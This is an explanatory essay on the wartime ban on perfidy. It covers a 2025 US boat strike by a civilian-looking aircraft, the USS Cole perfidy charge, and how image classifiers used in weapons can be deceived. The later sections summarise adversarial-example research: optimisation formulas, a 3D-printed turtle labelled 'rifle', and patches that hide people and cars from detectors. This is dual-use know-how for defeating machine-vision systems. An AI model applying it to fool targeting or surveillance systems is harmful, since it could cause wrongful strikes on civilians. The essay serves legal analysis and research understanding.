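# Perfidy, spoofing and responsibility when an enemy deceives an AI classifier

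## The rules on deception in war, and how a classifier decides

Perfidy is a kind of deception forbidden by the law of armed conflict (the rules that bind all sides during war, also called international humanitarian law). One side commits perfidy when it leads its enemy to believe that the law protects someone or something, intends to betray that belief, and kills, injures or captures people as a result. For example, a soldier commits perfidy by raising a white flag and then shooting the troops who come to take the surrender. Most other deception in war is lawful, including painting tanks to match the ground, building dummy airfields and broadcasting false orders.

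These rules developed around people deceiving other people. Armed forces now also use software to sort what their cameras and other sensors pick up. Much of that software is a classifier, a machine-learning model that assigns one of several labels to an input such as an image. Researchers showed more than a decade ago that a person can deliberately make a classifier err. If an enemy does this in war and a weapon kills the wrong people, both the deceiver and the deployer contributed to the deaths. The deceiver set out to make the system fail, while the deployer put it into use and could perhaps have chosen a better one or watched it more closely. Dividing responsibility between them means applying rules that states wrote long before such software existed.

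Most of those rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The United States is not a party, but it still has to follow the Hague Regulations of 1907 and customary law, the unwritten law that comes from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. Price (2020), who writes on perfidy in cyberspace, notes that lawyers generally treat the Protocol's rule on perfidy as a statement of customary law, though they still argue over some details.

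### What makes a deception perfidious

Article 37 of the Protocol makes it unlawful "to kill, injure or capture an adversary by resort to perfidy". A breach requires an invitation to believe in legal protection, an intent to betray that belief, and a resulting death, injury or capture.

The invitation can work in two directions. The deceiver may lead enemy soldiers to think that they themselves are safe, for instance by agreeing to a pause for collecting the wounded and then opening fire. Or the deceiver may lead them to think that they must hold their fire, as when gunmen dress as farmers. The treaty lists four examples:

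- feigning a surrender, or a wish to negotiate under a flag of truce;
- feigning wounds or sickness;
- feigning civilian, non-combatant status;
- feigning protected status (legal immunity from attack) with the signs, emblems or uniforms of the United Nations or of states outside the conflict.

In each case the false belief must be about the law of armed conflict itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of these treaties, wanted the ban to cover betrayals of moral obligation too. Several states refused because they found the idea too vague, according to *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* (Onishi, 2023). Lawyers also dispute whether a machine can hold the kind of belief the treaty article describes.

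Intent separates perfidy from fighting out of uniform. A fighter captured out of uniform may lose prisoner-of-war status, and with it the immunity from prosecution that soldiers have for lawful acts of war. But wearing civilian clothes is not in itself a war crime, as Corn (2023) explains in *The Case for Attempted Perfidy*. Corn compares two people in civilian dress. One is gathering intelligence that other forces may later use in an attack. The other has walked through the main gate of a military compound with concealed weapons. Only the second person's disguise is itself strong evidence of a plan to kill someone who trusts it.

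The required result makes the rule much narrower than its reputation suggests. Destroying a building or a car by a perfidious trick does not breach Article 37 if nobody is killed, injured or captured, as Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis (2015) point out in *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict*. Whether customary law forbids capture by perfidy is disputed. According to the International Cyber Law: Interactive Toolkit's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, the ICRC holds that it does and the United States holds that it does not, although the American statute on military commissions, which Price quotes, lists capturing. The International Criminal Court can try people for treacherous killing or wounding but not for treacherous capture, and the Case Matrix Network reports no international case law on the crime. Much of what follows about the limits of perfidy therefore rests on treaty text,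 drafting records and scholars' opinions.

The deception must also cause the harm fairly directly. A leading commentary on the Protocol, which Corn cites, gives the example of a fighter who feigns injury at an early stage of a plan that ends in a lethal ambush. This is not perfidy unless the feigning is directly linked to the deaths. The person deceived and the person killed can be different people. Price takes an example from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. A unit emails the enemy an offer to surrender at a certain place some days later, then ambushes the troops who arrive to accept it. This is perfidy even if none of the dead knew about the email, because their commander believed it and sent them.

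Watts's *Law-of-War Perfidy* distinguishes three kinds of perfidy. *Simple perfidy* is a false claim to legal protection, made with intent to betray the enemy's trust in that claim, that does not end in death, injury or capture and so does not meet the result requirement. *Prohibited perfidy* does end in one of those results. *Grave perfidy* is a still smaller class, which under the Protocol covers death or serious injury through abuse of protective emblems such as the red cross.

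Watts and Corn both think simple perfidy should not be lawful under Article 37. Corn gives the more concrete argument, that a soldier who survives an attack by a fake civilian will distrust the next civilian as much as a soldier who saw a comrade die. Corn would therefore punish attempted perfidy, and notes that the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, already punishes attempts at the crimes it lists. The drafters had reasons for the narrow rule. One, which Onishi finds in the negotiating record, was to let a soldier play dead to stay alive. Price emphasizes another consideration, that combatants need a standard clear enough for them to know in advance which deception is illegal. Older bans on "treachery" left that to each side's sense of fairness. Corn seems right about the effect on trust, and the law could exempt playing dead without letting off everyone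 whose ambush failed. But the narrow rule is in force, so an enemy who uses a false civilian identity to destroy an unmanned radar station has not breached Article 37.

### Ruses of war

The 1907 Hague Regulations permitted ruses, in an article that *I Spy* (Articles of War, 2025) quotes and treats as customary law. Article 37 of the Protocol keeps the permission and defines a ruse as an act that is meant to mislead the enemy or make them act recklessly, but that breaks no rule of the law of armed conflict and does not invite the enemy to trust in protection under that law. The treaty's examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. Military manuals, which Onishi quotes through an ICRC study, add many more, such as fake radio messages, moved landmarks, dummy guns, and dressing one unit's men in the uniforms of several units so that the enemy infers a larger force from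 prisoners and corpses.

Onishi uses a test from the legal scholar Robert Kolb, under which a ruse deceives the enemy about a fact, while perfidy deceives the enemy about the law. Painting a tank to look like scrub is a ruse, but painting it to look like an ambulance abuses a legal protection, even though both may fool the same camera. The test is harder to apply when a military object looks ordinary, because most ordinary things in a town are civilian.

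### Emblems, flags and uniforms

Two neighbouring articles cover some of what Article 37 misses. Article 38 bans improper use of the red cross, the red crescent and the Protocol's other distinctive signs and signals, deliberate misuse of the flag of truce and of the emblem for cultural property, and unauthorised use of the United Nations emblem. These bans apply even if nobody is harmed. Price gives the example of a small party that advances under a white flag solely to delay the enemy. If no death, injury or capture follows, the perfidy ban does not cover the trick, but it is still unlawful because the party misused the flag.

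Onishi explains that the emblem makes protection visible but does not create it, so a field hospital with no red cross on its roof is still protected. A soldier or a piece of software that checked only for the emblem would miss protected places that do not display it.

Article 39 bans any use of neutral states' flags, insignia or uniforms in an armed conflict. It bans using the enemy's own uniforms and insignia only during attacks or to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations. Henderson and colleagues describe the old customary right of a warship to fly a false flag, as long as the crew hauls it down and raises the true one before opening fire. They add that armies on land may not use false markings on their vehicles but have no duty to mark them. This matters for any system that recognises vehicles, because an unmarked military truck breaks no rule on marking.

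These rules descend from medieval ideas of chivalry. The Lieber Code, which the Union issued to its armies in 1863 during the American Civil War, allowed the death penalty for treacherous attempts to injure an enemy. The Hague Regulations banned treacherous killing and wounding in 1907, and the Protocol supplied the modern definition of perfidy in 1977.

Price gives two reasons for protecting trust in these signals. Enemies need a reliable way to communicate, or no one could surrender or negotiate and wars would end only in annihilation. More important, in Price's view, soldiers who spare civilians and the wounded need assurance that the other side may not lawfully use their restraint to kill them. Practice has not always matched this theory. FPRI's *Fighting Irregular Wars* (2025) cites reports that Iraqi Fedayeen fighters feigned surrender before attacking Coalition forces in 2003. It also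 describes Lieutenant Bernard James Barton, a British commando in the Second World War, who reportedly disguised himself as a shepherd and hid a gun in a bundle of sticks to reach and kill a German base commandant. Barton received the Military Cross.

### What the deceived side still owes

A party must still meet its own duties when an enemy deceives it. The basic duty is distinction. Under Article 48, every party must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct its operations only against the military ones. Article 51 forbids making civilians the object of attack. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those that fail the test of proportionality because the attacker may expect them to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

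Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in ...", so a battery that shoots down an incoming aircraft is attacking. The definition matters because the strictest duties apply to attacks. Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, but it requires more for attacks. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and refrain from launching it if they expect excessive harm. They must also give civilians an effective warning where circumstances permit. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or specially protected, someone must cancel or suspend the attack.

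Article 50 requires an attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian to presume that the person is one. Article 52 requires the attacker to presume, in case of doubt, that the enemy is not using houses, schools, places of worship or other normally civilian objects for military action.

Feasible precautions are those practicable in the circumstances at the time. A good disguise makes verification harder, so a commander may do everything practicable and still hit the wrong thing without breaking any rule. But an enemy known for disguises, or a sensor known to be easy to fool, gives the commander a reason to check again another way. How much a state must find out about such weaknesses before it fields a weapon is a question for weapon reviews, which the Protocol covers in a separate article.

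The side under attack also has duties. Article 58 requires each party, to the maximum extent feasible, to move civilians under its control away from military objectives, to avoid placing those objectives in or near densely populated areas, and to take other necessary precautions against the dangers of military operations. A party that disguises a command post as a clinic in the middle of a town may therefore breach its duties to its own civilians, regardless of how the disguise affects the enemy.

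### Three questions inside "blame"

People who ask who is to blame for a death in war may be asking who broke a rule, who owed precautions, or who must answer for the harm, and often they mean more than one of these. The answer to each can be a different party.

Human shields show that one side's blame does not reduce the other's. Suppose a force parks a rocket launcher in the courtyard of an apartment block and stops the residents from leaving, hoping that their presence will deter an air strike. That force has broken Article 51(7), which bans the use of civilians to shield military objectives, and has failed to take the precautions required by Article 58. The launcher is still a military objective, but the residents are still civilians, and under Article 51(8) the violation does not release the attacker from its obligations towards them, including precautions. The attacker therefore has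 to count the residents when it weighs proportionality, and has to consider using a smaller warhead, giving a warning or waiting for a better moment. If it destroys the block knowing that the expected deaths are excessive, both sides have broken the law. If it takes all three precautions and a proportionate strike still kills two residents, only the force that held them there has broken the law.

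Strictly, Article 51(8) applies to violations of Article 51, while perfidy falls under Article 37. But the result for a deceived attacker is much the same, because nothing in Article 57 excuses a party from taking precautions when its enemy cheats, and the protections in Article 51 apply "in all circumstances".

Different rules govern the responsibility of states and individuals for the harm. A state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party that violates the rules must pay compensation if the case demands it, even if no guilty individual has been identified. Criminal guilt is personal. The International Criminal Court has jurisdiction only over natural persons, and a prosecutor must prove what the accused did and, as a rule, what the accused knew and intended.

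A state can therefore often be in breach without any of its own personnel having committed a crime. The Rome Statute covers treacherous killing, intentional attacks on civilians and the use of human shields, but it contains no separate crime of failing to take precautions. An officer who approves a poorly tested targeting system in good faith may put the state in breach of Article 57 without committing a war crime. The enemy who fooled the system may have committed a serious war crime, or no crime at all if the trick was a lawful ruse.

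### How a classifier reaches a decision

A classifier for military vehicles starts with an image, which a computer stores as a grid of numbers recording the brightness and colour of each point. The model multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers, using millions of internal values called weights. To train the model, developers run it on images that people have labelled and adjust the weights little by little until the outputs match the labels. The model learns to identify a tank from whatever patterns went along with that label in the training images, not from a written definition. Those patterns may include the shape of a turret and the colour of the ground behind it.

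At the end comes one raw score per label. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. If *z* stands for the raw scores, the final score for label *i* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₙ)).

A hypothetical system with three labels might give an image raw scores of 4 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "ambulance". The formula converts these to final scores of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Because the final scores must add up to one across the available labels, the system will also score a combine harvester as some mixture of tank, truck and ambulance.

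To turn the scores into a decision, someone sets a threshold, say 0.80, and the system treats anything whose "tank" score exceeds it as a target. Depending on the weapon, it then alerts an operator or strikes. In the example, 0.84 exceeds the threshold. If an enemy could alter the vehicle's appearance so that the raw score for "tank" fell from 4 to 3, with the other two unchanged, the final score would drop to about 0.67 and the system would not treat the tank as a target. An input designed in this way to make a model give a wrong output is called an adversarial example.

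A weapon's classifier can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is treating something as a target when it is not one, such as mistaking an ambulance for a tank. A *false negative* is failing to treat a real target as one. Deceivers may want either. An army that hides its tanks wants false negatives, which deprive the deployer of a military advantage. A party that wants its enemy to waste missiles, or to commit an atrocity in front of cameras, wants false positives. When the object struck is civilian, these are the errors that the rules on distinction and precautions exist to prevent.

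Raising the threshold means fewer ambulances are hit but more tanks are missed. How bad this trade-off looks also depends on how rare real targets are. If 10 of the 1,000 vehicles on a road are tanks, a classifier that flags 90 per cent of tanks and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else will flag 9 tanks and about 20 other vehicles. More than two thirds of the vehicles it flags are not tanks, even though its error rates seem low.

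In principle, a deployer could derive the threshold from the harm each error would do. If the score *p* really is the probability that the vehicle is a tank, striking risks a wrongful strike with probability 1 − *p*, and holding back risks missing a tank with probability *p*. Striking has the lower expected harm only when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *N*), where *F* is the harm of a false positive and *N* that of a false negative. Someone who thinks a wrongful strike is nineteen times as bad as a missed tank would set the threshold at 0.95. The Protocol requires attackers to presume civilian status "in case of doubt" but does not specify how much doubt is enough, so whoever sets the threshold in effect decides this for every vehicle the system assesses.

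The calculation also depends on its first assumption. A score of 0.95 means a 95 per cent chance of a tank only if about 95 per cent of past vehicles with that score turned out to be tanks. Developers check this on images that nobody has tampered with. An enemy trying to fool the system picks inputs for which that rate does not hold, and the operator cannot tell from the score that this has happened.

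## The 2025 boat strike by an aircraft that looked civilian

On 2 September 2025 the US military attacked a boat that the Trump administration said was smuggling drugs, and killed 11 people. In January 2026 reporters revealed that the attacking aircraft had looked like a civilian plane, and lawyers began to debate whether that made the strike perfidious. As far as anyone has reported, the people on the boat judged the aircraft by eye, without a classifier, so the case tests the legal rules without the complication of software.

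### The aircraft and the official answers

Savage, Schmitt and colleagues reported the strike for The New York Times in *US attacked narco-boat with aircraft that looked like a civilian plane*, citing officials, some of whom had seen surveillance video of the attack. The aircraft lacked the usual military grey paint and markings, and it carried its munitions inside the fuselage instead of visibly under the wings. It swooped low enough for the people on the boat to see it. Before the first strike, the boat turned back towards Venezuela, apparently because those aboard had seen the plane. The aircraft's transponder, which broadcasts its identity by radio, was sending a military tail number.

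The officials would not say exactly what the plane looked like. According to The Washington Post's *U.S. plane used in boat strike*, it belonged to a fleet of crewed Air Force aircraft in civilian colours, which the military uses when grey paint would be a disadvantage. One official told the Post that the plane was already painted this way before planning for the operation began.

Newsday (2026) reported that the first strike killed nine people. Two men climbed onto the overturned hull and appeared to wave at the aircraft before a second strike killed them. Most of the public argument has been about the second strike, because the law of war forbids attacks on the shipwrecked, but the argument about perfidy mainly concerns the first strike.

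The Pentagon's press secretary responded that every aircraft goes through a procurement process that checks compliance with the law of armed conflict. That may show that the military can lawfully own such a plane, which even critics accept. Todd Huntley, a retired Navy lawyer who advised special operations forces, told the Times that using one could be lawful in a hostage rescue, with munitions aboard for self-defence. Pentagon officials also said, according to CBS News' *U.S. attack on alleged drug boat from Venezuela*, that the military used this plane because the operation came together quickly, and not to mislead anyone.

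No official finding on the disguise appears to be public as of early December 2026. In May the Pentagon's inspector general announced a review of whether commanders followed the standard targeting procedure in the boat strikes, but it does not cover whether the strikes were legal. In August The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon's yearly account of civilian casualties included no civilian deaths from the boat strikes, and quoted an official who called the account "sickening". The strikes continued, and Turse (2026), in *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes*, put the death toll after one year at 227.

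### Whether there was a war

The ban on perfidy applies only in armed conflict. President Trump has declared that the United States is in a non-international armed conflict (a war between a state and a non-state group) with 24 gangs and cartels on a secret list. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, the Justice Department reportedly reached the same conclusion in a classified opinion, which also held that troops who kill smugglers have a soldier's immunity from prosecution.

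Most of the specialists quoted in the newspapers reject this. Just Security, a website on national security law, published the fullest analysis. It argues that a war of this kind requires an organised armed group on the other side and violence above a certain intensity, and that neither existed on 2 September. Without a war, the United States did not breach the ban on perfidy, but it also had no right to kill enemy fighters, so the killings violated the victims' right to life and may have been murder under domestic law. The disguise makes no legal difference on this view, because the treaty requiring aircraft to carry registration marks exempts military and other state aircraft. Human Rights Watch's *New Questions on September US Boat Strike* (2026) also treats the deaths as extrajudicial executions, and considers perfidy only on the administration's premise that a war exists.

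The administration can call the killings lawful only if there was a war, but then the rules on deception apply. Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force lawyer at Duke University, thinks the critics have a problem too, since they allege a war crime while denying that there was a war. But they can consistently hold that the strike was murder if there was no war and perfidy if there was. Huntley made this point to the Post: "even if you buy their argument, it's a violation of international law."

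There is some doubt about whether the ban applies to wars against non-state groups. Article 37 belongs to a treaty on wars between states, and the US Defense Department's manual discusses perfidious attack only in that setting. The Rome Statute and the ICRC's study of customary law extend the ban to both kinds of war, which Just Security considers the better view. The United States would find it hard to disagree, because it is prosecuting a man for perfidy over an attack by al-Qaeda.

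### Proving an intent to betray

Suppose there was a war and the ban applied. Steven Lepper, a retired major general and former deputy head of the Air Force's legal corps, told the Times that the strike was a war crime if the paint disguised the plane's military nature and the plane came close enough for this to trick the crew into failing to flee or surrender. Huntley instead emphasized "relying on its civilian appearance to gain the confidence of the enemy".

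Dunlap (2026), in *Perfidious planes?*, objects that Lepper's version omits the intent to betray. The boat's crew might have mistaken the aircraft for a civilian one because of its paint, even if the attackers didn't intend to gain their trust.

Dunlap sees no reason why the attackers would have wanted the people on the boat to lower their guard, since those people could not harm the aircraft or outrun it. Just Security makes the same argument from the Defense Department's manual, under which the false claim must be made "in order to secure a military advantage over the opponent". American forces destroyed boats without trouble in the later strikes, so they would hardly have needed deception for the first.

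This is a good argument, but it assumes that the only possible advantages were keeping the aircraft safe and stopping the boat from escaping. Lepper's mention of surrender suggests another. A crew that recognised an attack aircraft might have stopped and surrendered, which would have made it unlawful to kill them. They might also have jumped overboard. In an attack that October, two men escaped the follow-up strike because they swam away from the wreckage after the first missile. This does not show that anyone chose the plane to prevent a surrender, but it does mean that the crew's helplessness cannot rule out a motive.

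Dunlap also argues that there was no trust to betray. In September 2025 the Times quoted a source who claimed that the people on board "spotted a military aircraft stalking them", and they then turned round. If they knew it was military, the disguise had failed and cannot have caused their deaths. Dunlap is right that the Times should have reconciled this with its January report. The turn is weaker evidence that they knew, since smugglers have reason to avoid any aircraft that might report them. This was the first strike of the campaign, so even a crew that suspected a government plane could have expected a patrol boat rather than a missile.

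Dunlap also argues that an aircraft can look civilian without looking legally protected. Traffickers fly civilian aircraft themselves, and in a war a plane that serves the enemy's operations is a lawful target. If the boat's crew thought the aircraft belonged to their own side, they would have held no belief about legal protection. The argument is legally correct, but nothing in the reporting suggests that the crew thought the aircraft was their side's, and their turning back fits poorly with that belief.

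Just Security also says the ban arguably covers only deception meant to kill or wound people, so it might not apply if the military was aiming at the boat and its cargo and the deaths were only a consequence. The reported orders make it hard to accept that the deaths were only a consequence. According to the Post, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth approved killing the passengers as well as sinking the boat and destroying the drugs. After a classified briefing, Representative Adam Smith told PBS that the order was "Destroy the drugs, kill the 11 people on the boat." Senator Tom Cotton said after a briefing that Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the strike, denied receiving any order to "kill them all". But Cotton was describing an order to leave no survivors, which Bradley could truthfully deny even if he had orders to kill the people aboard.

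Because the plane already had its civilian paint, any intent to betray must lie in the decision to use it that day. Officials told CBS that they were in a hurry, which would be an innocent reason for that decision. Later strikes used recognisable military aircraft such as Reaper drones, perhaps because the planners had more time or because lawyers had objected. Some Pentagon officials did debate the disguise after the strike, according to the Post.

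The government holds the evidence that could settle this. In *Reed Statement on Congressional Investigation of Trump’s Boat Strike Campaign*, Reed asked the Pentagon for the orders, the unedited videos, and the recordings and chat logs of commanders and aircraft. Without such records, Dunlap and Just Security are right that nobody has proved intent.

### Paint against radio

Dunlap goes further and calls the transponder signal "clear evidence that there was no intent to feign civilian status". A crew posing as civilians would presumably not broadcast a military identity. Huntley and other specialists who spoke to the Times replied that the signal did not make the attack lawful, because the people on the boat probably had no equipment to receive it.

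One question is whether the aircraft's appearance invited a false belief. Article 37 refers to inviting the confidence "of an adversary", so the test is what that adversary could perceive. The aircraft's transponder signal was true, but the crew could not receive it, so it did not correct the false impression the aircraft's appearance gave. Dunlap answers that an attacker has no duty to make sure its targets own a receiver, and that surprise attacks are lawful. Both points are true, but they do not cover an attacker who gives a false assurance. A grey plane with its transponder off would have given the crew no warning, but it would not have invited a false belief.

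The radio signal does matter to the other question, what the planners intended, but how much depends on what they thought the crew could receive. Dunlap notes that suitable receivers are not very expensive, and cites a Times report, published the day before the strike, that cartels were importing scanners to detect government drones. If the planners expected a scanner on the boat, broadcasting a military identity would have ruined any plan to pass as civilian, so the signal is good evidence that they had no such plan. But if they didn't expect one, the signal would hardly have interfered with such a plan. It could have been meant for air traffic controllers and other pilots, so it reveals little about what the planners wanted the crew to believe.

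A defender with both a camera and a receiver would have been better off than the crew. A classifier working from the camera might have labelled the plane an airliner while the receiver reported a military tail number, and the conflict would have told an operator that one of them was wrong. Software that used only one of those inputs would have given no such warning. (Whether deceiving only a machine can be perfidy is a separate problem.)

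### The rule on unmarked aircraft

According to Just Security, the military may have broken a different rule, one that does not depend on intent. In armed conflict, only military aircraft may carry out attacks. The rule goes back to the 1923 Hague Rules of Air Warfare, which never became binding but are treated by lawyers as authoritative. Under British, Canadian and German military manuals, an aircraft must carry military markings to count as military. A plane without them could not lawfully attack, regardless of what the people on the boat believed about it.

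The rule that bars civilian aircraft from attacking may not apply in wars against non-state groups, because states use police aircraft in them, according to the Harvard manual on air and missile warfare. The American manual defines military aircraft loosely and accepts that markings are sometimes "superfluous", but it cites a 1976 Air Force pamphlet that requires them on aircraft in combat. Lepper told the Times that an aircraft should not fight if people cannot identify it as a combatant. Dunlap is right that this is a poor definition of perfidy, but it is a fair summary of the rule on markings.

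### The USS Cole charge

The American case against Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri also depends on the attackers' civilian appearance, but there the targets were American. On 12 October 2000, two suicide bombers steered a boat full of explosives alongside the destroyer USS Cole while it refuelled in Aden, Yemen, and killed 17 sailors. Prosecutors at Guantanamo accuse Nashiri of directing the plot, and perfidy is the first charge on the U.S. Army's list. *The United States' Radical Charges Against Al-Nashiri* (Opinio Juris, 2011) describes the prosecution's theory that the bombers exploited the legal protection of civilians to get close. Prosecutors cite the civilian boat, the bombers' civilian clothes and their waving at the crew.

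Nashiri's lawyers replied in their *Defense Motion to Dismiss Charge I for Tu Quoque* (2014) that an attacker may hide hostile intent, and commits perfidy only by actively claiming protection. They argued that a wave is too ambiguous to be such a claim. They also cited the San Remo Manual, an expert restatement of the law of naval warfare, which lists seven kinds of vessel that a warship may not imitate. The list includes passenger ships but not ordinary harbour craft.

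The motion's strongest examples are historical. In the Second World War, Australian commandos dressed as local fishermen entered Singapore harbour in a Japanese fishing boat and fixed mines to seven ships. The American intelligence service built a remote-controlled boat bomb disguised as a fishing vessel, with a dummy helmsman that swayed at the tiller. General MacArthur approved its dispatch in 1945, but the war ended before anyone used it. These examples are a problem for the prosecution, but they give the defence only limited support because the commandos were attacking ships, the boat bomb never killed anyone, and both operations came before the 1977 treaty named feigned civilian status as perfidy.

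Intent is much easier to infer here than in the 2025 strike. A boat with visible weapons would have had little chance of getting alongside a destroyer, so the bombers needed to look harmless. They also gave a friendly wave, and no one has suggested that they sent any signal that revealed who they were. The meaning of the wave is still open to argument, and American officials have read waving differently in the two cases. Prosecutors treat the bombers' wave as an invitation to trust them, while Admiral Bradley told lawmakers that the two men waving on the wreckage did not appear to be surrendering.

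The Cole case raises the same question of whether there was a war. Nashiri's lawyers argue that the United States was at peace in October 2000, as the president publicly stated at the time. The commission's judge rejected this argument in 2013, and Opinio Juris' *Judge Pohl* (2013) sharply criticises the ruling. Black's *United States, Jurisprudence Related to the Bombing of the U.S.S. Cole* records that a federal appeals court refused to stop the trial in 2016 but called the existence of hostilities an open question.

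A judge found Nashiri mentally competent in October 2026, clearing the way for the first death-penalty trial before the Guantanamo commissions (Rosenberg, *Trial Judge Finds Defendant in USS Cole Bombing Case Competent*, 2026). Jury selection opened on 2 November (AFP, *Trial of accused USS Cole attack mastermind opens at Guantanamo*, 2026). The court needs 12 officers and six alternates, and had provisionally seated seven by mid-November (EconoTimes, *Marine Officer Joins Provisional USS Cole Panel as Selection Continues*, 2026). A verdict on the perfidy charge would be a rare ruling on how far a civilian appearance goes toward proving perfidy.

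### Why the victims' mistake is no defence

If the missing records showed that someone chose the plane so that the boat's crew would think it harmless, the American side would be responsible for that deception. The people who chose or used the plane for that purpose would be criminally guilty, but whoever had painted it earlier for other missions would not.

The attackers could not defend themselves by arguing that a more careful lookout would have noticed the missing tail markings, because Article 37 has no exception for careless trust. Such an exception would encourage people to treat every civilian plane as hostile, a danger that Michael Meier, a former US Army expert on the law of war, raised with CBS.

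If the crew recognised the aircraft as military, as Dunlap's account has it, the disguise did not cause their deaths and the killing was not perfidious. At most it was attempted perfidy of the kind that Corn wants the law to punish.

The Navy may well ask whether the Cole's sailors should have challenged the boat, and change its procedures, but the bombers would be no less guilty whatever it found. The sailors had no duty to the bombers to see through the disguise, and the smuggling boat's crew had no such duty to the US military. A deployer whose classifier is deceived by a disguise may be in a different position, because the people its weapon then kills are often civilians, and the deployer owes civilians precautions under Article 57.

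## The 3D-printed turtle and other objects that classifiers misread

The aircraft in the 2025 boat strike and the boat that bombed the USS Cole looked harmless to people. A disguise meant to fool a classifier does not have to look like anything in particular to a person, and in the earliest experiments people could hardly see the disguise.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choice. A computer can run this search because a network is one long formula, so calculus can show whether slightly brightening any point in the image would raise or lower the score for that label. In one published set, the network labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. The changes were so faint that the researchers magnified them tenfold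 to show them in print.

The direction of the changes mattered more than their size. When the researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still got about half of them right. It got none right when the changes were much weaker but designed for that network. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed this to networks behaving largely like simple sums. A small colour photograph, 224 pixels on each side, holds about 150,000 numbers. If every number moves very slightly in whichever direction raises the "ostrich" score, the effects add up to a large change in the score. Random noise moves some numbers in the right direction and others in the wrong one, so most of its effect cancels out.

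Szegedy and colleagues also found that changes designed for one network often fooled others, including networks trained on separate images. Among pairs of networks that read handwritten digits, the error rate ranged from 2 to 87 per cent. An enemy without a copy of a weapon's classifier could therefore practise on a substitute, but could not be sure that the same changes would fool the weapon.

### How the turtle became a "rifle"

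In these experiments the researchers altered image files directly. An enemy who has not broken into a weapon's computer has to change the scene in front of the camera instead. Other researchers had printed adversarial images on paper and fooled a classifier through a phone camera held roughly straight on, but the effect tended to disappear when the angle or the light changed. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) addressed this by searching for alterations that would fool the classifier across a range of angles and lighting.

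The researchers began with a computer model of a turtle and picked a wrong label, "rifle", at random. They kept the turtle's shape fixed and changed only its surface colours. A program drew the turtle as a camera might see it, at many angles and distances, in different lighting and against different plain backgrounds. The classifier scored each view for "rifle", and the program calculated which colour changes would raise that score. It adjusted the pattern slightly to raise the average score over a batch of views, drew new views and repeated the process. The simulated views included camera noise and printing errors because the printed turtle would have to fool the classifier despite both.

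In symbols, the program looked for the surface pattern *x*′ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[ log *P*(rifle | *t*(*x*′)) − *λ* · *d*(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*)) ]

Here *x* is the original pattern, *t* is one way of viewing the turtle, and *t*(*x*′) is the resulting picture. *P* is the classifier's final score, from the softmax formula, and E is the average over all views. The last term, *d*, measures how much the altered and original turtles differ in colour, and *λ* sets how heavily that difference counts. The program maximises the average logarithmic score for "rifle", minus a penalty for visible change.

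The logarithm gives extra weight to views where the "rifle" score is low. Raising the score from 0.01 to 0.1 in one view adds about 2.3 to the total, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only about 0.6. The resulting pattern therefore tends to fool the classifier from nearly every angle, rather than perfectly from the front and not at all from behind.

The researchers then printed the turtle in colour and took 100 photographs of it from a wide range of viewpoints. The classifier labelled 82 per cent of them "rifle", gave another 16 per cent some other wrong label, and labelled 2 per cent correctly. It labelled a printed turtle with ordinary colours correctly every time. A baseball designed to pass for an espresso was less effective, with 59 per cent of photographs labelled "espresso" and 10 per cent labelled correctly.

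A weapon that mistook the turtle for a rifle would be making a false positive error. Athalye and colleagues had a great advantage over most enemies, because they were attacking a public classifier and could calculate exactly how each colour affected each score. Someone attacking a secret military system would have to steal a copy or design the object using a substitute classifier. Szegedy and colleagues found that images made to fool one classifier also fool others, but at uneven rates.

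### Hiding people and vehicles

Armies usually have more use for false negatives. The software is often a detector, which finds objects in a scene, draws a box around each and labels it. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a square patch, about 40 centimetres across, for a person to hold in front of the body. They used a search like the one used to design the turtle, but aimed to lower the detector's score for the presence of any object.

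When the researchers pasted the patch into test photographs, the share of people the detector found fell from 100 per cent to 26.46 per cent. The starting figure is 100 because they used the detector's own results on the unaltered photographs as the list of people present. A patch of random noise reduced the share only to 87.14 per cent, so covering part of the body explains little of the drop. A patch designed to lower only the score for "person" was much less effective, leaving 77.58 per cent detected. One version of the patch came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

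These figures are for patches pasted digitally onto images. Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed patch and reported that it worked quite well if held in the right place, but they did not count successes. The patch did not work well against a detector with a different design.

Tests on vehicles seen from the air are closer to military use, but their results conflict. For *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) filmed real cars with printed patches from a building 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports the outdoor results from that test. On the street, a patch on the roof cut the detector's average score for a car to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level. Strips laid on the ground around the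 car had done best in computer tests but were weaker outdoors, where the score stayed at 43 per cent of normal in one case and 75 per cent in another. The detector misses a car only if the score falls below its detection threshold.

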